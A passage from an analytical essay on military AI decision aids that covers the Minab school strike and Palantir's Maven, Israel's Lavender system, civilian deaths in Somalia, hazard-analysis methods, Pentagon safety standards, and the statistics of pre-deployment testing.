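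If the officials are right, this was an unusual form of automation bias, because staff apparently took the lack of a warning from Maven to mean that it had checked for problems and found none, when it wasn't doing that check. Making Maven's existing functions more accurate would not have fixed that. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. One unnamed person told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies.

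A faster pace could have contributed by putting more old records to use and leaving less time to check them. Suppose one record in 500 wrongly lists a civilian building as military, and reviewers catch 80 per cent of these errors. A list of 200 targets would then lead to an average of 0.08 mistaken strikes, and a list of 1,000 to 0.4. If hurried reviewers catch only 40 per cent, the list of 1,000 would lead to an average of 1.2, which is 15 times the figure for the shorter list, even though the software has made no mistakes and the records are no less accurate.

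The best argument against blaming the campaign's pace is that the error went uncorrected for years when there was no time pressure. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019, but the main database still hadn't been corrected by 2026. A slower campaign might have hit the same school a week later. It is also unclear whether the civilian-harm team would have questioned the site, although its job included mapping the civilians around a target, which is a different task from confirming an old military label.

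### The Pentagon's unpublished report

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, ordered the investigation, which began in March 2026. By September, officials said it had been nearly complete for several months. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reported that the military had also delayed an intelligence review tied to the strike. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that advisers to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to withhold the findings until at least after the elections. A Pentagon official said only that the investigation was ongoing. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would force the report's release.

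The claim that staff relied too much on AI therefore comes from unnamed people describing a document that the public can't read. They may have described it accurately, but they could have chosen which findings to pass on. An official who wants to protect the intelligence analysts has a reason to emphasise the software's role, just as Palantir has a reason to emphasise the role of the data.

In September, a UN fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in another strike the same day. According to The Daily Beast's *U.S. Suspected of War Crimes After School Missile Strike*, the mission wrote that the failure to update the targeting information and confirm that the building was a military objective went beyond negligence. It said American forces had known of a substantial risk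 of hitting a civilian object and had acted recklessly. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the report isn't binding. An attacker has to verify a target whatever software it uses, so the mission could reach this finding without determining what part Maven played.

### Lavender in Gaza

The claims about Israel's Lavender system come mainly from an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, which +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call published in April 2024. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender scored nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak it had marked about 37,000 people. The officers said that the army approved wide use of these lists after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding about 90 per cent correct. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on each name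 before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 were wrongly marked. Gaza had roughly 2.3 million people, so a system can make that many errors while wrongly marking only about one harmless person in 600. As with the ship on a quiet patrol, a low error rate can still produce many false alarms when most of what the system checks is harmless.

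Checking only the target's sex would catch few of these errors. Suppose 10 of every 100 people on the list are wrongly marked, and one of those 10 is a woman. The check removes her but leaves the nine men, so the share of errors on the list falls from 10 per cent to about 9.

The 10 per cent figure also depends on what counted as a correct answer. One of Abraham's sources said that the developers had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely in training and had included civil defence workers. If the people checking the sample used the term as loosely, they would have counted some civilians as correct identifications.

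The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying that it doesn't use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently and that commanders assess the expected civilian harm case by case. Part of this dispute may be about words, since software that cross-references sources and returns a scored list could be called a database or an AI system. The disagreement about review is more substantial. No published inquiry has established how often analysts examined a target independently and how often someone only glanced at it for 20 seconds.

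The officers also said that commanders had permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill one junior militant. Making Lavender more accurate would not have changed that limit. In *Is AI already killing people by accident?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that the decision to tolerate large numbers of civilian casualties in Gaza was probably a bigger problem than the algorithms.

### Did Maven raise civilian deaths in Somalia?

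According to Manson, Maven's image-recognition software reached an American base in Somalia in December 2017. In November 2026 the monitoring group Airwars and The Intercept compared the two years before the software arrived with the two years after. Airwars collects reports of civilian harm and gives a range for each strike. These are its minimum counts, as Bot Mutiny summarises them, and the deaths per strike and the changes are calculated from them.

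| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | × 2.4 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 | × 3.2 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | × 1.3 |
| Strikes reported to harm civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | × 1.4 or more |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the rise in the number of strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The rise in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 or so occurred because the average strike killed more civilians.

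The change in the share of harmful strikes could easily be due to chance. About 9 of the 64 strikes (one in seven) were harmful, compared with about 31 of the 153 (slightly over one in five). If the underlying risk had stayed the same, samples of this size would still differ by at least this much roughly 30 per cent of the time. The average number of deaths per strike is even less certain, because one strike that kills ten people changes it considerably.

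A change in strike policy also complicates the comparison. The Intercept (2019) reported that President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived. Commanders had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Amnesty International found that strikes surged the following month, according to Space Daily's *Civilian deaths mount as US drone strikes in Somalia escalate*. Purkiss (2018) counted at least 161 strikes in Yemen and Somalia during Trump's first year, more than triple the number the year before. That year ended weeks after Maven reached Somalia, so Maven can't have caused most of the increase.

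The "before" period therefore mixes about 15 months under the strict rules with nine under the loose ones. A better comparison would be between those nine months and the period after Maven arrived, though it would include few strikes. It still wouldn't show which later strikes used Maven, because the Pentagon rarely discloses this. If Maven contributed to a quarter of them and the rest harmed civilians at the old rate of one in seven, about 37 per cent of the Maven strikes would have had to harm civilians to bring the overall rate up to one in five. Such a large effect is possible, but looser rules alone could explain the same rise.

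Maven may also have helped keep the number of strikes high after 2017, since its purpose was to find more targets faster. If so, comparing deaths per strike would miss part of its effect. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known conflicts. His remark suggests that practice there was loose in general, which makes the software's effect even harder to isolate.

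The death counts are disputed. In early 2020, The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* reported Airwars' estimate of 71 to 139 civilians killed since 2007, while US Africa Command acknowledged two. The 2026 comparison gives a higher minimum, 104 deaths, for only four of those years, so Airwars has presumably added cases or changed how it counts. If it found more missed cases from the later period, better records would explain some of the apparent rise.

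Shabibi acknowledges the other causes, and the article says that establishing AI's role is "nigh impossible" without better disclosure. The headline in The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, is true about the timing, but many readers will take it as a claim about cause, which the data don't support. The data also don't show that Maven was harmless, since it could have made some strikes worse without clearly changing these totals.

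### Do the aids protect civilians?

There is a reasonable case that AI decision aids could help protect civilians. Software can compare thousands of old and new images that no staff has time to examine, and it doesn't get tired. At Minab, a simple search might have prevented the strike. An aid that does the routine work could also give officers more time to consider who is near the target. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war.

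The public evidence for this is weak. Palantir sells the product and gave no figures to support its statement. The anomalies that its new function reportedly caught are more relevant, but the account comes from one unnamed person, who didn't say how many there were or whether any would have led to a strike on civilians. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. However, secrecy would hide a real improvement, just as it keeps critics from showing that Maven raised civilian deaths.

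Albergotti compares military AI to driverless cars, which he says have far fewer fatal accidents than human drivers even though individual crashes dominate the news. The comparison is useful but limited, because researchers can calculate car crash rates from police and insurance records and the distance driven. Outsiders can't calculate a similar rate for military decision aids, since they can't count how often the aids are used and the parties to a conflict disagree about the deaths.

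Total civilian deaths could also rise even if each strike killed fewer civilians. If an aid halves the civilian deaths per strike but its speed lets commanders carry out three times as many strikes, total deaths rise by 50 per cent. Albergotti himself raises this possibility when he writes of deadly errors "at scale". More strikes early on might shorten the war and save lives later, but testing that would require knowing how long the war would have lasted without the extra strikes.

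Marcus says that nobody will know whether AI helps or hurts until the military does empirical studies of collateral damage. Such studies would compare strikes under the same rules, with and without an AI aid, and would need a reliable count of the dead. Official investigations may not provide that count, or may not treat a death as a sign that anything went wrong. Pulitzer Center (2023) describes a Pentagon inquiry that acknowledged a 2018 strike in Somalia had killed a woman and a child, and found that the forces involved had followed standard procedures. Africa Command's figures from early 2020 included only two civilian deaths in more than a decade of strikes, which would have given a study that relied on them little to analyse.

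## How can hazards be identified before an aid is deployed?

Investigators learned what had gone wrong on the Vincennes and in the Patriot batteries only after people had died. Engineers prefer to find such hazards by analysis, before an aid is deployed. Three widely used methods differ mainly in their starting point. Failure-mode analysis starts with a part of the system, a fault tree starts with a mishap, and STPA starts with an instruction that one part of the system gives another.

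### Failure-mode analysis: what can each part do wrong?

Engineers list every part of the system and its job. For each part, they write down how it could do that job wrongly, what would result, and how anyone would notice. Many teams then score each failure mode from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores to decide what to fix first.

For a friendly fighter returning to the ship, part of the list might look like this.

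| Part | What it can do wrong | Effect | How the crew might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transponder receiver | Stops working and records "no reply" | Every friendly aircraft looks suspicious | All tracks fall silent at once |
| Tracking software | Swaps two aircraft that cross | The fighter inherits an attacker's history | The altitude jumps suddenly |
| Classifier | Labels the fighter hostile | The officer sees a false target | The pilot calls in by voice |
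| Display | Keeps an old label after the classifier has corrected it | The officer acts on a withdrawn warning | No sign at all |

The display fault deserves attention even if it is rare, because the crew would have no reason to suspect it. Engineers could make labels fade once they are a few seconds old.

The method suits parts with a few known faults, such as a receiver that either works or doesn't. A learned classifier is harder to analyze this way, because a single row, "labels a friendly aircraft hostile", covers thousands of situations with different causes. Engineers who examine parts one at a time can also miss harm that results from two faults together or occurs without any fault.

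### Fault trees: what combination produces this mishap?

To build a fault tree, engineers start with one mishap, such as shooting down the friendly fighter, and work backwards to its causes. They join causes with an OR gate if any one of them is enough, and with an AND gate if all of them must occur. They continue until they reach events whose probability they can estimate. They then add the probabilities under an OR gate if the events are rare, and multiply them under an AND gate if the events are independent.

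Suppose one returning fighter in 1,000 has a dead transponder, and the classifier labels half of those hostile. In another one approach in 5,000, a track swap produces the same wrong label. The officer fires on one wrong label in ten. Then

P(shoot-down) = (0.001 × 0.5 + 0.0002) × 0.1 = 0.00007

or seven shootdowns in 100,000 approaches.

Now suppose that half of the transponder failures come from an electrical fault that also disables the pilot's radio. In those cases the officer calls, gets no reply, and fires 80 per cent of the time. The total rises to about 25 in 100,000, although the transponders, the tracking software and the classifier are as reliable as before. An engineer who treated "wrong label" and "officer fires" as independent events would underestimate the risk by a factor of 3.5.

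A fault tree also covers only the mishap at its top, so the method misses any mishap that nobody has thought of. Its contents depend on who draws it. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, expects five experienced engineers to draw five different trees for the same system, and regards this as legitimate disagreement.

### STPA: which instructions are unsafe, even if nothing breaks?

In 2016 a Tesla running on Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. US accident investigators found that the system could not recognise a crossing lorry and that its design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. No part had broken. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, uses the crash to explain the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who argues that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety.

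Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has four steps. First, analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. Second, they draw a diagram of who or what gives instructions to whom, and what information comes back. Third, for each instruction, they look for situations in which it would be unsafe to give it, withhold it, give it too early or too late, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. Fourth, they work out why a person or machine might act in each of these unsafe ways.

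Controllers often give unsafe orders because they have a wrong picture of the situation. According to Dobbe, any controller, human or machine, needs a goal, a way to act, a way to observe the result, and a model of the thing it controls. The Patriot officer in 2003 had a goal and a way to act, but he was wrong about which mode the batteries were in. His order was safe in one mode and lethal in the other. An analyst who had checked the order against each mode could have found the danger in advance, though this is easier to say in hindsight.

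STPA produces constraints, such as "no launcher may become ready in automatic mode while the only target is unconfirmed", but it doesn't estimate how likely a violation is. A programme that can fund only five of fifty fixes therefore gets little help in choosing them. Analysts also have many cases to consider. With 20 instructions, four ways for each to be unsafe and five situations, there are 400. They can still miss a hazard if their diagram omits a link, such as a chat channel that officers use informally.

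### The Navy students' analysis

Cruz and colleagues combined parts of these methods in their study of air and missile defence. They divided an engagement into four functions (sensing, communicating, engaging and assessing the kill) and listed 30 safety concerns across them. These include losing a track, miscalculating where a threat will hit, launching the wrong interceptor and mistaking a miss for a kill.

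They sorted the causes into four types. Operational failures occur within or between systems, such as a launcher malfunction. AI programming failures are errors in the software or in what it has learned. Adversarial attacks include hacking and deliberate deception. Human-machine interaction failures include confusing displays and lack of trust.

The team then drew trees for three scenarios. In the first, a missile that may carry a nuclear warhead is heading for the United States, and the aid recommends a different response from the one in the crew's standing procedures. The second is the drone swarm that the destroyer's aid fails to recognise, and the third is an attack on an airfield in which two aids disagree.

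The trees contain 29 failure modes, some of which belong to more than one type. The team classified 19 as at least partly operational, 15 as involving AI programming, eight as involving human-machine interaction and two as involving an adversary. The small number of adversarial failures is surprising for an analysis of air defence, and may reflect the team's method more than the danger.

### Two aids and one airfield

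In the airfield scenario, Patriot batteries protect the base, a longer-range system called THAAD covers the base and a nearby city, and American fighters patrol overhead. Enemy bombers launch cruise missiles from so far away that the local sensors don't detect them. Distant early-warning radars do, and an aid at the higher command passes the warning to the aid at the base. The higher command's aid also recommends attacking the bombers, but the local aid selects the missiles as targets instead.

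The mishap at the top of the tree is a successful attack on the base. It can happen because nobody engages a threat, or because the forces that engage it can't stop it. Cruz and colleagues placed seven failure modes under these two hazards.

| Hazard | Failure mode | Likelihood | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat not engaged | Higher aid can't process a refusal | High | Serious | High |
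| Threat not engaged | Higher aid updates its advice too late | Medium-low | Serious | Moderate |
| Threat not engaged | Local command mistrusts the higher aid | Medium-low | Critical | Moderate |
| Threat not engaged | Procedure for disagreement is inadequate | Medium-high | Critical | High |
| Threat not engaged | Higher aid doesn't learn what the base did | Medium | Serious | Moderate |
| Threat not stopped | Higher aid assigns the wrong forces | High | Critical | High |
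| Threat not stopped | Local command picks the wrong forces | High | Critical | High |

Several of these modes can combine. Suppose the local command sends its fighters after the missiles, but the higher aid can't process the refusal and nobody reports the change. The higher aid still lists the fighters as attacking the bombers, so it sends no others, and the bombers return with a second salvo. Either fault alone might be harmless, because someone could phone in the change if the software failed, or the software could record it if nobody called. But without an agreed procedure for disagreement, both faults are likely to occur together, and separate ratings for the seven modes don't capture this.

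An STPA analyst could start with the recommendation to attack the bombers and assume that both aids work as designed.

| How the instruction can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Given in the wrong situation | The fighters leave for the bombers when nothing else can stop the missiles |
| Not given | Each aid assumes that the other has assigned someone to the bombers |
| Badly timed | The higher aid changes its advice after the fighters have used their weapons |
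| Continued too long | The fighters chase bombers that have already launched everything |

Two well-designed aids could also keep reversing their recommendations. Suppose each one covers whatever the other has left uncovered, and both update every ten seconds. If both start with the bombers, each detects that nobody is engaging the missiles and switches to them. Ten seconds later, both switch back because nobody is engaging the bombers. The officers receive new advice every ten seconds, but neither program contains an error that its developers could find by testing it alone.

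The team proposes that the aids share decisions in real time and accept each other's refusals, under requirements agreed on by all the services. That would help with the missing information, but a commander would still have to decide before the attack whether this base matters more than the targets the bombers could hit next. The team also recommends studying which level of command should run such aids, since the higher level may lack local information.

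### The failure missing from the list

None of the 29 failure modes describes an operator who accepts wrong advice, although they include mistrust of the aid, late decisions and poor training. The capstone opens with a story about a young officer who hesitates over a correct warning until the software shoots down the missile without him. Its conclusion does warn about overreliance, but bases the warning on the mistaken claim that Aegis classified the Iranian airliner as a fighter.

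The omission also affects the ratings. Cruz and colleagues rate user error as highly likely but minor in impact, reasoning that the AI will be making the recommendations. But the user is also supposed to catch the AI's mistakes. If user error is common, that protection is weak, and the impact of user error should be rated as high as that of the worst recommendation the user might approve.

A method from a British engineering consultancy would make such an omission harder. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) have analysts draw the person's activities and the machine's side by side and mark every point where information passes between them. At each point, analysts check whether the machine's output could be inaccurate, biased in one direction, different each time for the same input, oversensitive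 to small changes, presented without its uncertainty, or unreliable near the edge of the conditions the designers planned for. They also check whether the person might use the output in a way the designers didn't intend, or stop using it.

In one invented example, an aid advises air traffic controllers where to fit an unplanned landing into the queue. If the recommended order keeps changing, or takes too long to understand, some controllers will ignore the aid and others will accept its advice without understanding it. The analysts trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects. One cause is that a tiny change in an arrival time reorders the whole queue. Engineers can reduce this by requiring a larger change before the aid revises its advice. The same fix would make the two aids at the airfield revise their advice less often, but they would respond more slowly when the situation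 really has changed.

The method is plausible, but the paper gives no evidence that analysts who use it find more hazards than others do. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) reviews earlier research and describes how unclear authority at the start of a project can lead to poor awareness later, and how fixing one problem can aggravate another. Both are reasons to trace effects widely. Staff may also hide a fault by working around it. For example, if a sergeant at the airfield always phones the higher command when the aids disagree, the fault will not show in exercises until that sergeant is away.

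### When AI drafts the list of hazards

The Navy's school also wanted to know whether AI could help with the safety analysis. Language models can now fill in failure-mode tables and draw fault trees in minutes. Siddique cites mixed results from tests of such drafts. In one test, 64 per cent of the answers contained something useful. In another, four models produced valid scenarios only 19 to 37 per cent of the time. In a third, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe instructions that ChatGPT-4 listed for an STPA analysis. Newer models may well do better.

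Siddique's main concern is that analysts who read a draft first search less widely for hazards themselves, a problem that a better draft wouldn't remove. These analysts think in the draft's categories, spend their time checking its contents, and doubt any hazard they find that isn't in it. Their managers also give them less time after seeing how quickly the draft was produced.

He puts assumed numbers on this. An analyst working alone finds 85 per cent of the hazards, and the AI finds 65 per cent. The draft's categories leave the analyst with 80 per cent of their normal ability to find something new, checking leaves 30 per cent of that, self-doubt 70 per cent, and the shorter schedule 60 per cent. Multiplied together, these leave about 10 per cent. The analyst and the AI then find

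0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85 ≈ 0.68

or 68 per cent of the hazards, fewer than the analyst would have found alone. If the analyst works first and the AI then looks for gaps, the model gives 90 per cent.

Nobody has measured these factors in safety work. The comparison also leaves out the shorter schedule, which favours the second arrangement. If managers cut the analyst's time by the same 40 per cent in both cases, and the analyst finds proportionally fewer hazards, the human-first figure falls to about 67 per cent and the order makes no real difference. The model therefore supports protecting the analyst's time as much as it supports having the analyst go first.

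Working separately also lets a team estimate how many hazards it has missed. Suppose an analyst lists 20 hazards and an AI independently lists 15, of which 12 are on both lists. The AI found 12 of the analyst's 20, or 60 per cent. If its 15 hazards are also 60 per cent of all hazards, there are about 25 in total. The two lists contain 23 different hazards, so about two are missing. This is probably an underestimate, since some hazards are hard for both to find. But if the analyst reads the AI's list first and keeps all 15 items, the same calculation gives an estimate of zero missing hazards, however many were missed.

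### How reliable are the ratings?

Once a team has listed the hazards, it has to decide which matter most. Cruz and colleagues placed each failure mode on a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against impact. They acknowledge that they relied on their experience because they couldn't calculate the risks of hypothetical systems. Their results show that such scores can be unstable.

In their conclusion, they call the probability of the airfield scenario low, but further down the same page they score its risk 4 × 4, for medium-high likelihood and severe consequences. They also describe the conflicting advice in the nuclear missile scenario as having a minor impact, but later rate that scenario's consequences as severe. The text gives all three scenarios a severity of 4, but the printed matrix appears to show severities of 2, 3 and 4. Those are the likelihood scores in the text, so someone probably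 swapped the axes.

The ratings "low" and "medium-high" could both be right if they refer to different events. Suppose two aids clash in one engagement in 1,000, and half of those clashes let an attack through. A clash is then unlikely, but a hit is likely once a clash has happened. Many of the team's ratings are conditional in this way. The team rates a failure as highly likely because, in the scenario it wrote, the developers hadn't programmed the aid to avoid it. Such ratings are of little use for estimating how often the failure would happen in a real fleet.

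The team averaged the ratings for each scenario. The table shows the number of ratings and a further average, with low, moderate and high scored as 1, 2 and 3.

| Scenario | Low | Moderate | High | Average | Team's overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear missile | 4 | 6 | 6 | 2.1 | Moderate |
| Drone swarm | 1 | 5 | 3 | 2.2 | High |
| Airfield | 0 | 3 | 4 | 2.6 | High |

By this arithmetic, the drone swarm should also be rated moderate, though the team may have averaged the underlying scores instead. Either way, a possible nuclear strike on the United States is rated a lower risk than an attack on one ship. Averaging is the wrong method because one serious failure alone can cause the mishap. Adding seven trivial failure modes to the airfield scenario would have lowered its average to 1.8, or moderate, without making the base any safer.

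The scoring framework also came from another field. The US standards institute NIST wrote it to manage security and privacy risks in information systems, which helps explain why the capstone rates encryption failures and power cuts alongside missile attacks, and why its remedies include firewalls and backups. These precautions are sensible, but the two aids at the airfield could still disagree even if every record were secret, accurate and available. The team's summary lists "programming" as the remedy for that disagreement and for 17 other entries, without specifying what an engineer should build.

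The students were rating systems that didn't exist yet, and professionals might be more consistent. But more experience wouldn't fix a score with no defined meaning. A useful rating is for a specific event over a stated period or number of engagements. Several people should rate the event separately, so that any disagreement is visible before anyone averages their ratings.

### What if the enemy adapts?

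Berzins objects to multiplying severity by a fixed probability because this ignores the difference between peace and war. The objection is stronger if the enemy adapts, because the probability of an attack then depends on which weaknesses engineers have fixed.

Suppose a drone swarm gets past a ship's defences 20 per cent of the time and a low-flying missile 5 per cent. In the past, one attack in ten used a swarm and the rest used missiles. At those rates, an average of 2 swarm attacks and 4.5 missile attacks succeed in every 100 attacks. A team that can improve only one defence would choose the one against missiles, because they cause more of the successful attacks. If it cuts the missiles' success rate to 1 per cent and the mix of attacks stays the same, the expected total falls from 6.5 to 2.9 per 100. But an opponent who notices will send only swarms and succeed 20 per cent of the time.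 If the team had instead cut the swarms' success rate to 5 per cent, the opponent could do no better than 5 per cent with either weapon.

One reply is to keep the usual formula but calculate risk separately for peace, crisis and war. This answers the objection about peace and war, but it doesn't solve the problem of an opponent who switches weapons.

Engineers could instead assume that the enemy will always choose the most effective attack. Leveson already defines a hazard by what happens under worst-case conditions. Under this assumption, however, every weakness an enemy could exploit looks urgent, including some that no enemy will ever discover.

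Game theory can account for both sides' choices, and Berzins lists it as an open research question. Suppose an aid tuned for swarms lets through 5 per cent of swarms and 20 per cent of missiles, while one tuned for missiles lets through 25 per cent of swarms and 5 per cent of missiles. If every ship uses the same setting, the enemy can succeed at least 20 per cent of the time. If four ships in seven use the swarm setting and the enemy can't tell which, either attack succeeds about 14 per cent of the time. An ordinary risk matrix cannot produce this answer. The calculation requires knowing the enemy's options and what the enemy can observe. Mixing settings would also mean that sailors who moved between ships had to relearn how their aid behaves.

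The objection matters less for mishaps that the enemy doesn't choose, such as friendly fire. A navy can count how many of its own aircraft return to a carrier and how often their transponders fail. But an enemy can still raise the risk by attacking as those aircraft return.

### How the Pentagon's standard rates advice

MIL-STD-882E, the US Defense Department's system safety standard, rates most hazards on a matrix of severity and probability. The department issued this edition in 2012 and amended it in 2023. The "remote" probability band runs from one in 1,000 down to one in a million, so two hazards with the same rating can differ a thousandfold in probability.

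According to the standard, engineers usually can't use past data to estimate how likely software is to fail. Instead, they rate how much control the software has over a hazard and combine this rating with the severity of the worst outcome. This gives a criticality level from 1 to 5, with 1 the most demanding.

| Category | What the software does | Level if someone could die |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment, and nobody can step in | 1 |
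| Semi-autonomous | Leaves time for an independent safeguard, or displays information on which the operator must act immediately | 1 |
| Redundant fault-tolerant | Needs someone to complete its command, or informs critical decisions, with several independent backups | 2 |
| Influential | Informs the operator's decision, but the operator needn't act to avoid a mishap | 3 |
| No safety impact | Has no role in the hazard | 5 |

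At level 1, developers must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, detailed design and code, and test it in depth for safety. At level 3, they can skip the analysis of detailed design and code. Classifying the aid as merely influential therefore saves developers work, and they can easily argue for that classification by saying that the officer makes the decision.

The same aid can fit two categories, depending on the error. If it fails to flag a missile, the crew must act at once to survive, which fits the description of semi-autonomous software. If it labels a friendly fighter hostile, the crew can avoid the mishap by doing nothing, which fits "influential" software. The categories therefore require less scrutiny of the second error, even though an officer who has 25 seconds and expects an attack is unlikely to do nothing.

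An officer is also not an independent backup if they rely on the same silent transponder that misled the classifier. A safer rule would be to base an aid's hazard rating on what happens when a busy operator follows its advice, and to lower the rating only if exercises show that operators catch its errors.

Software can do great harm without controlling any equipment. Dobbe describes a Dutch system that scored families for their risk of benefit fraud. Officials made the decisions, and they wrongly accused more than 26,000 families.

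Even the most demanding level of rigour may not suit a learned model, because reviewers can learn little from its code about how it will label a new track. Berzins points out that existing software safety standards assume people wrote the rules the software follows. A Navy technical panel reviews the software that controls the Navy's weapons. An aid that summarises cables for planners controls no weapon, so the panel may never review it, even if its summary leads the staff to plan a strike.

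### Who accepts the risk that remains?

After engineers have reduced the risk as far as they can, someone must formally accept the residual risk before the system exposes people to it. Under US defence policy, the risk's rating determines who must accept it. A service's acquisition executive, its most senior buyer of equipment, accepts high risks. A programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, accepts serious risks, and the programme's own manager accepts medium and low ones. A representative of the system's users must agree before anyone accepts a high or serious risk.

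Small changes in scoring can therefore move the decision to accept a risk up or down several ranks. For a hazard that could kill someone, the matrix gives a medium risk if the mishap is "improbable" and a high risk if it is "probable". The programme manager, who is also responsible for cost and schedule, could accept the medium risk without higher approval. If a team rated the airfield's likelihood as both low and medium-high, its choice between the two ratings could determine whether the acquisition executive heard about the risk.

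The users' representative speaks for the crew that uses the aid. The pilots flying home to the carrier also bear the risk, but they don't use the aid, so the representative might not speak for them.

A risk acceptance also applies to a particular system. If engineers later find that a known hazard is riskier than they thought, someone has to accept the risk again. This works for a launcher that stays the same for ten years. But when a contractor replaces the language model inside a planning aid, or retrains a classifier every month, the risk may rise without anyone noticing, and the old acceptance stays in force until someone repeats the analysis.

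## What can testing before deployment prove?

Whoever accepts the residual risk of an aid needs to know roughly how often it fails. A single bad test result shows that the aid can fail, but showing that it fails very rarely takes many more trials, run under conditions like those in which the crew will use it.

### The model, the aid and the crew

Engineers can test a model on its own by running recorded tracks through it and comparing its labels with the known identities. A computer can label a million tracks overnight, but recordings are often cleaner than a live radar feed. Suppose a model labels 99.5 per cent of recorded tracks correctly. At sea, crossing aircraft and faulty receivers spoil 2 per cent of the tracks, and the model labels only half of those correctly. Its accuracy falls to 98.5 per cent, which means three times as many errors as in the recorded test. Engineers will discover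 this only if they test the aid with its sensors, in real weather and with real aircraft.

An aid that passes that test can still perform badly when a crew uses it, because they may misread its display, accept its wrong labels or reject its correct ones. Operational testing is meant to catch these problems. POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from an advocacy group, explains that such tests assess whether a weapon will be useful in combat, not only whether it meets its technical specifications.

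The crew also needs a realistic workload. The operator in the queue example was late on 22 per cent of tracks when one arrived each minute and on 74 per cent when 1.8 arrived each minute, so a test at the slower rate would understate delays at the faster one. Boredom is harder to reproduce. On a quiet watch, the aid in an earlier example showed a wrong label about once in 33 hours, so testing how a crew handles 30 wrong labels would take about 1,000 hours. If testers fitted them all into one afternoon, the crew would see a wrong label every few minutes and soon start checking everything.

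More realistic tests therefore tend to have fewer trials. The table uses assumed numbers of trials to show how much a perfect score would prove in each case.

| What the testers run | Trials without a failure | Failure rate is probably below |
|---|---|---|
| The model on recorded tracks | 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 |
| The aid with its sensors, on live approaches | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| The aid with trained crews, in simulated raids | 60 | 1 in 20 |

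A developer who advertises the first figure may be telling the truth, but a captain needs the last one.

### The rule of three

The right-hand column comes from a short calculation. If an aid fails in a share p of trials, and the trials are independent, the chance that it passes all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers want to know how large p could be before a perfect score became implausible, which by convention means that it would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. So they set

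(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

and take logarithms, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n trials without a failure, its failure rate is below 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that an aid fails less than once in 10,000 tracks, testers need 30,000 tracks without a failure. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot units fired on two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 allied flights. Showing that a new system had a lower rate would take about 61,500 trials without a failure.

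A single failure among the 30,000 tracks would raise the bound to about 1.6 in 10,000, and the testers would need about 47,000 tracks in total to bring it back down. This assumes the engineers don't change the model. If they retrain it to remove the fault, it is strictly speaking a new model, and the testers have to start the count again.

Even a test with no failures gives less assurance than it seems to. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, point out that after n hours of testing without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of another n hours without one is only about 50 per cent. Likewise, if a system handles 30,000 tracks in testing without a failure, the chance that it will handle another 30,000 without one is about 50 per cent. Ten ships that each follow 500 objects a day would reach that number in six days.

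The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the 30,000 tracks come from 30 days at sea, and the aid fails only in a certain kind of weather. Tracks from the same day share the same weather, so the testers have sampled the weather only 30 times. If the aid never fails, they can conclude only that such weather occurs on fewer than about one day in ten.

Testers can save effort by testing hard cases directly. If one returning fighter in 1,000 has a dead transponder, 30,000 random approaches will include only about 30 such fighters. Testers could instead ask pilots to switch off their transponders and run 30 approaches instead of 30,000. If the aid made no errors, that would put its failure rate for these fighters below about 10 per cent, so dead transponders would account for fewer than one failure in 10,000 approaches. This method depends on knowing how often transponders fail, and it covers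 only the faults that somebody thought of.

### Why war breaks the calculation

The rule of three also assumes that the trials represent the conditions of use. Bloomfield and Rushby say this requires testers to draw cases at random from the "operational profile" (the mix of situations the system will actually meet), reproduce the environment, and judge every result correctly. It also requires the future to resemble the past.

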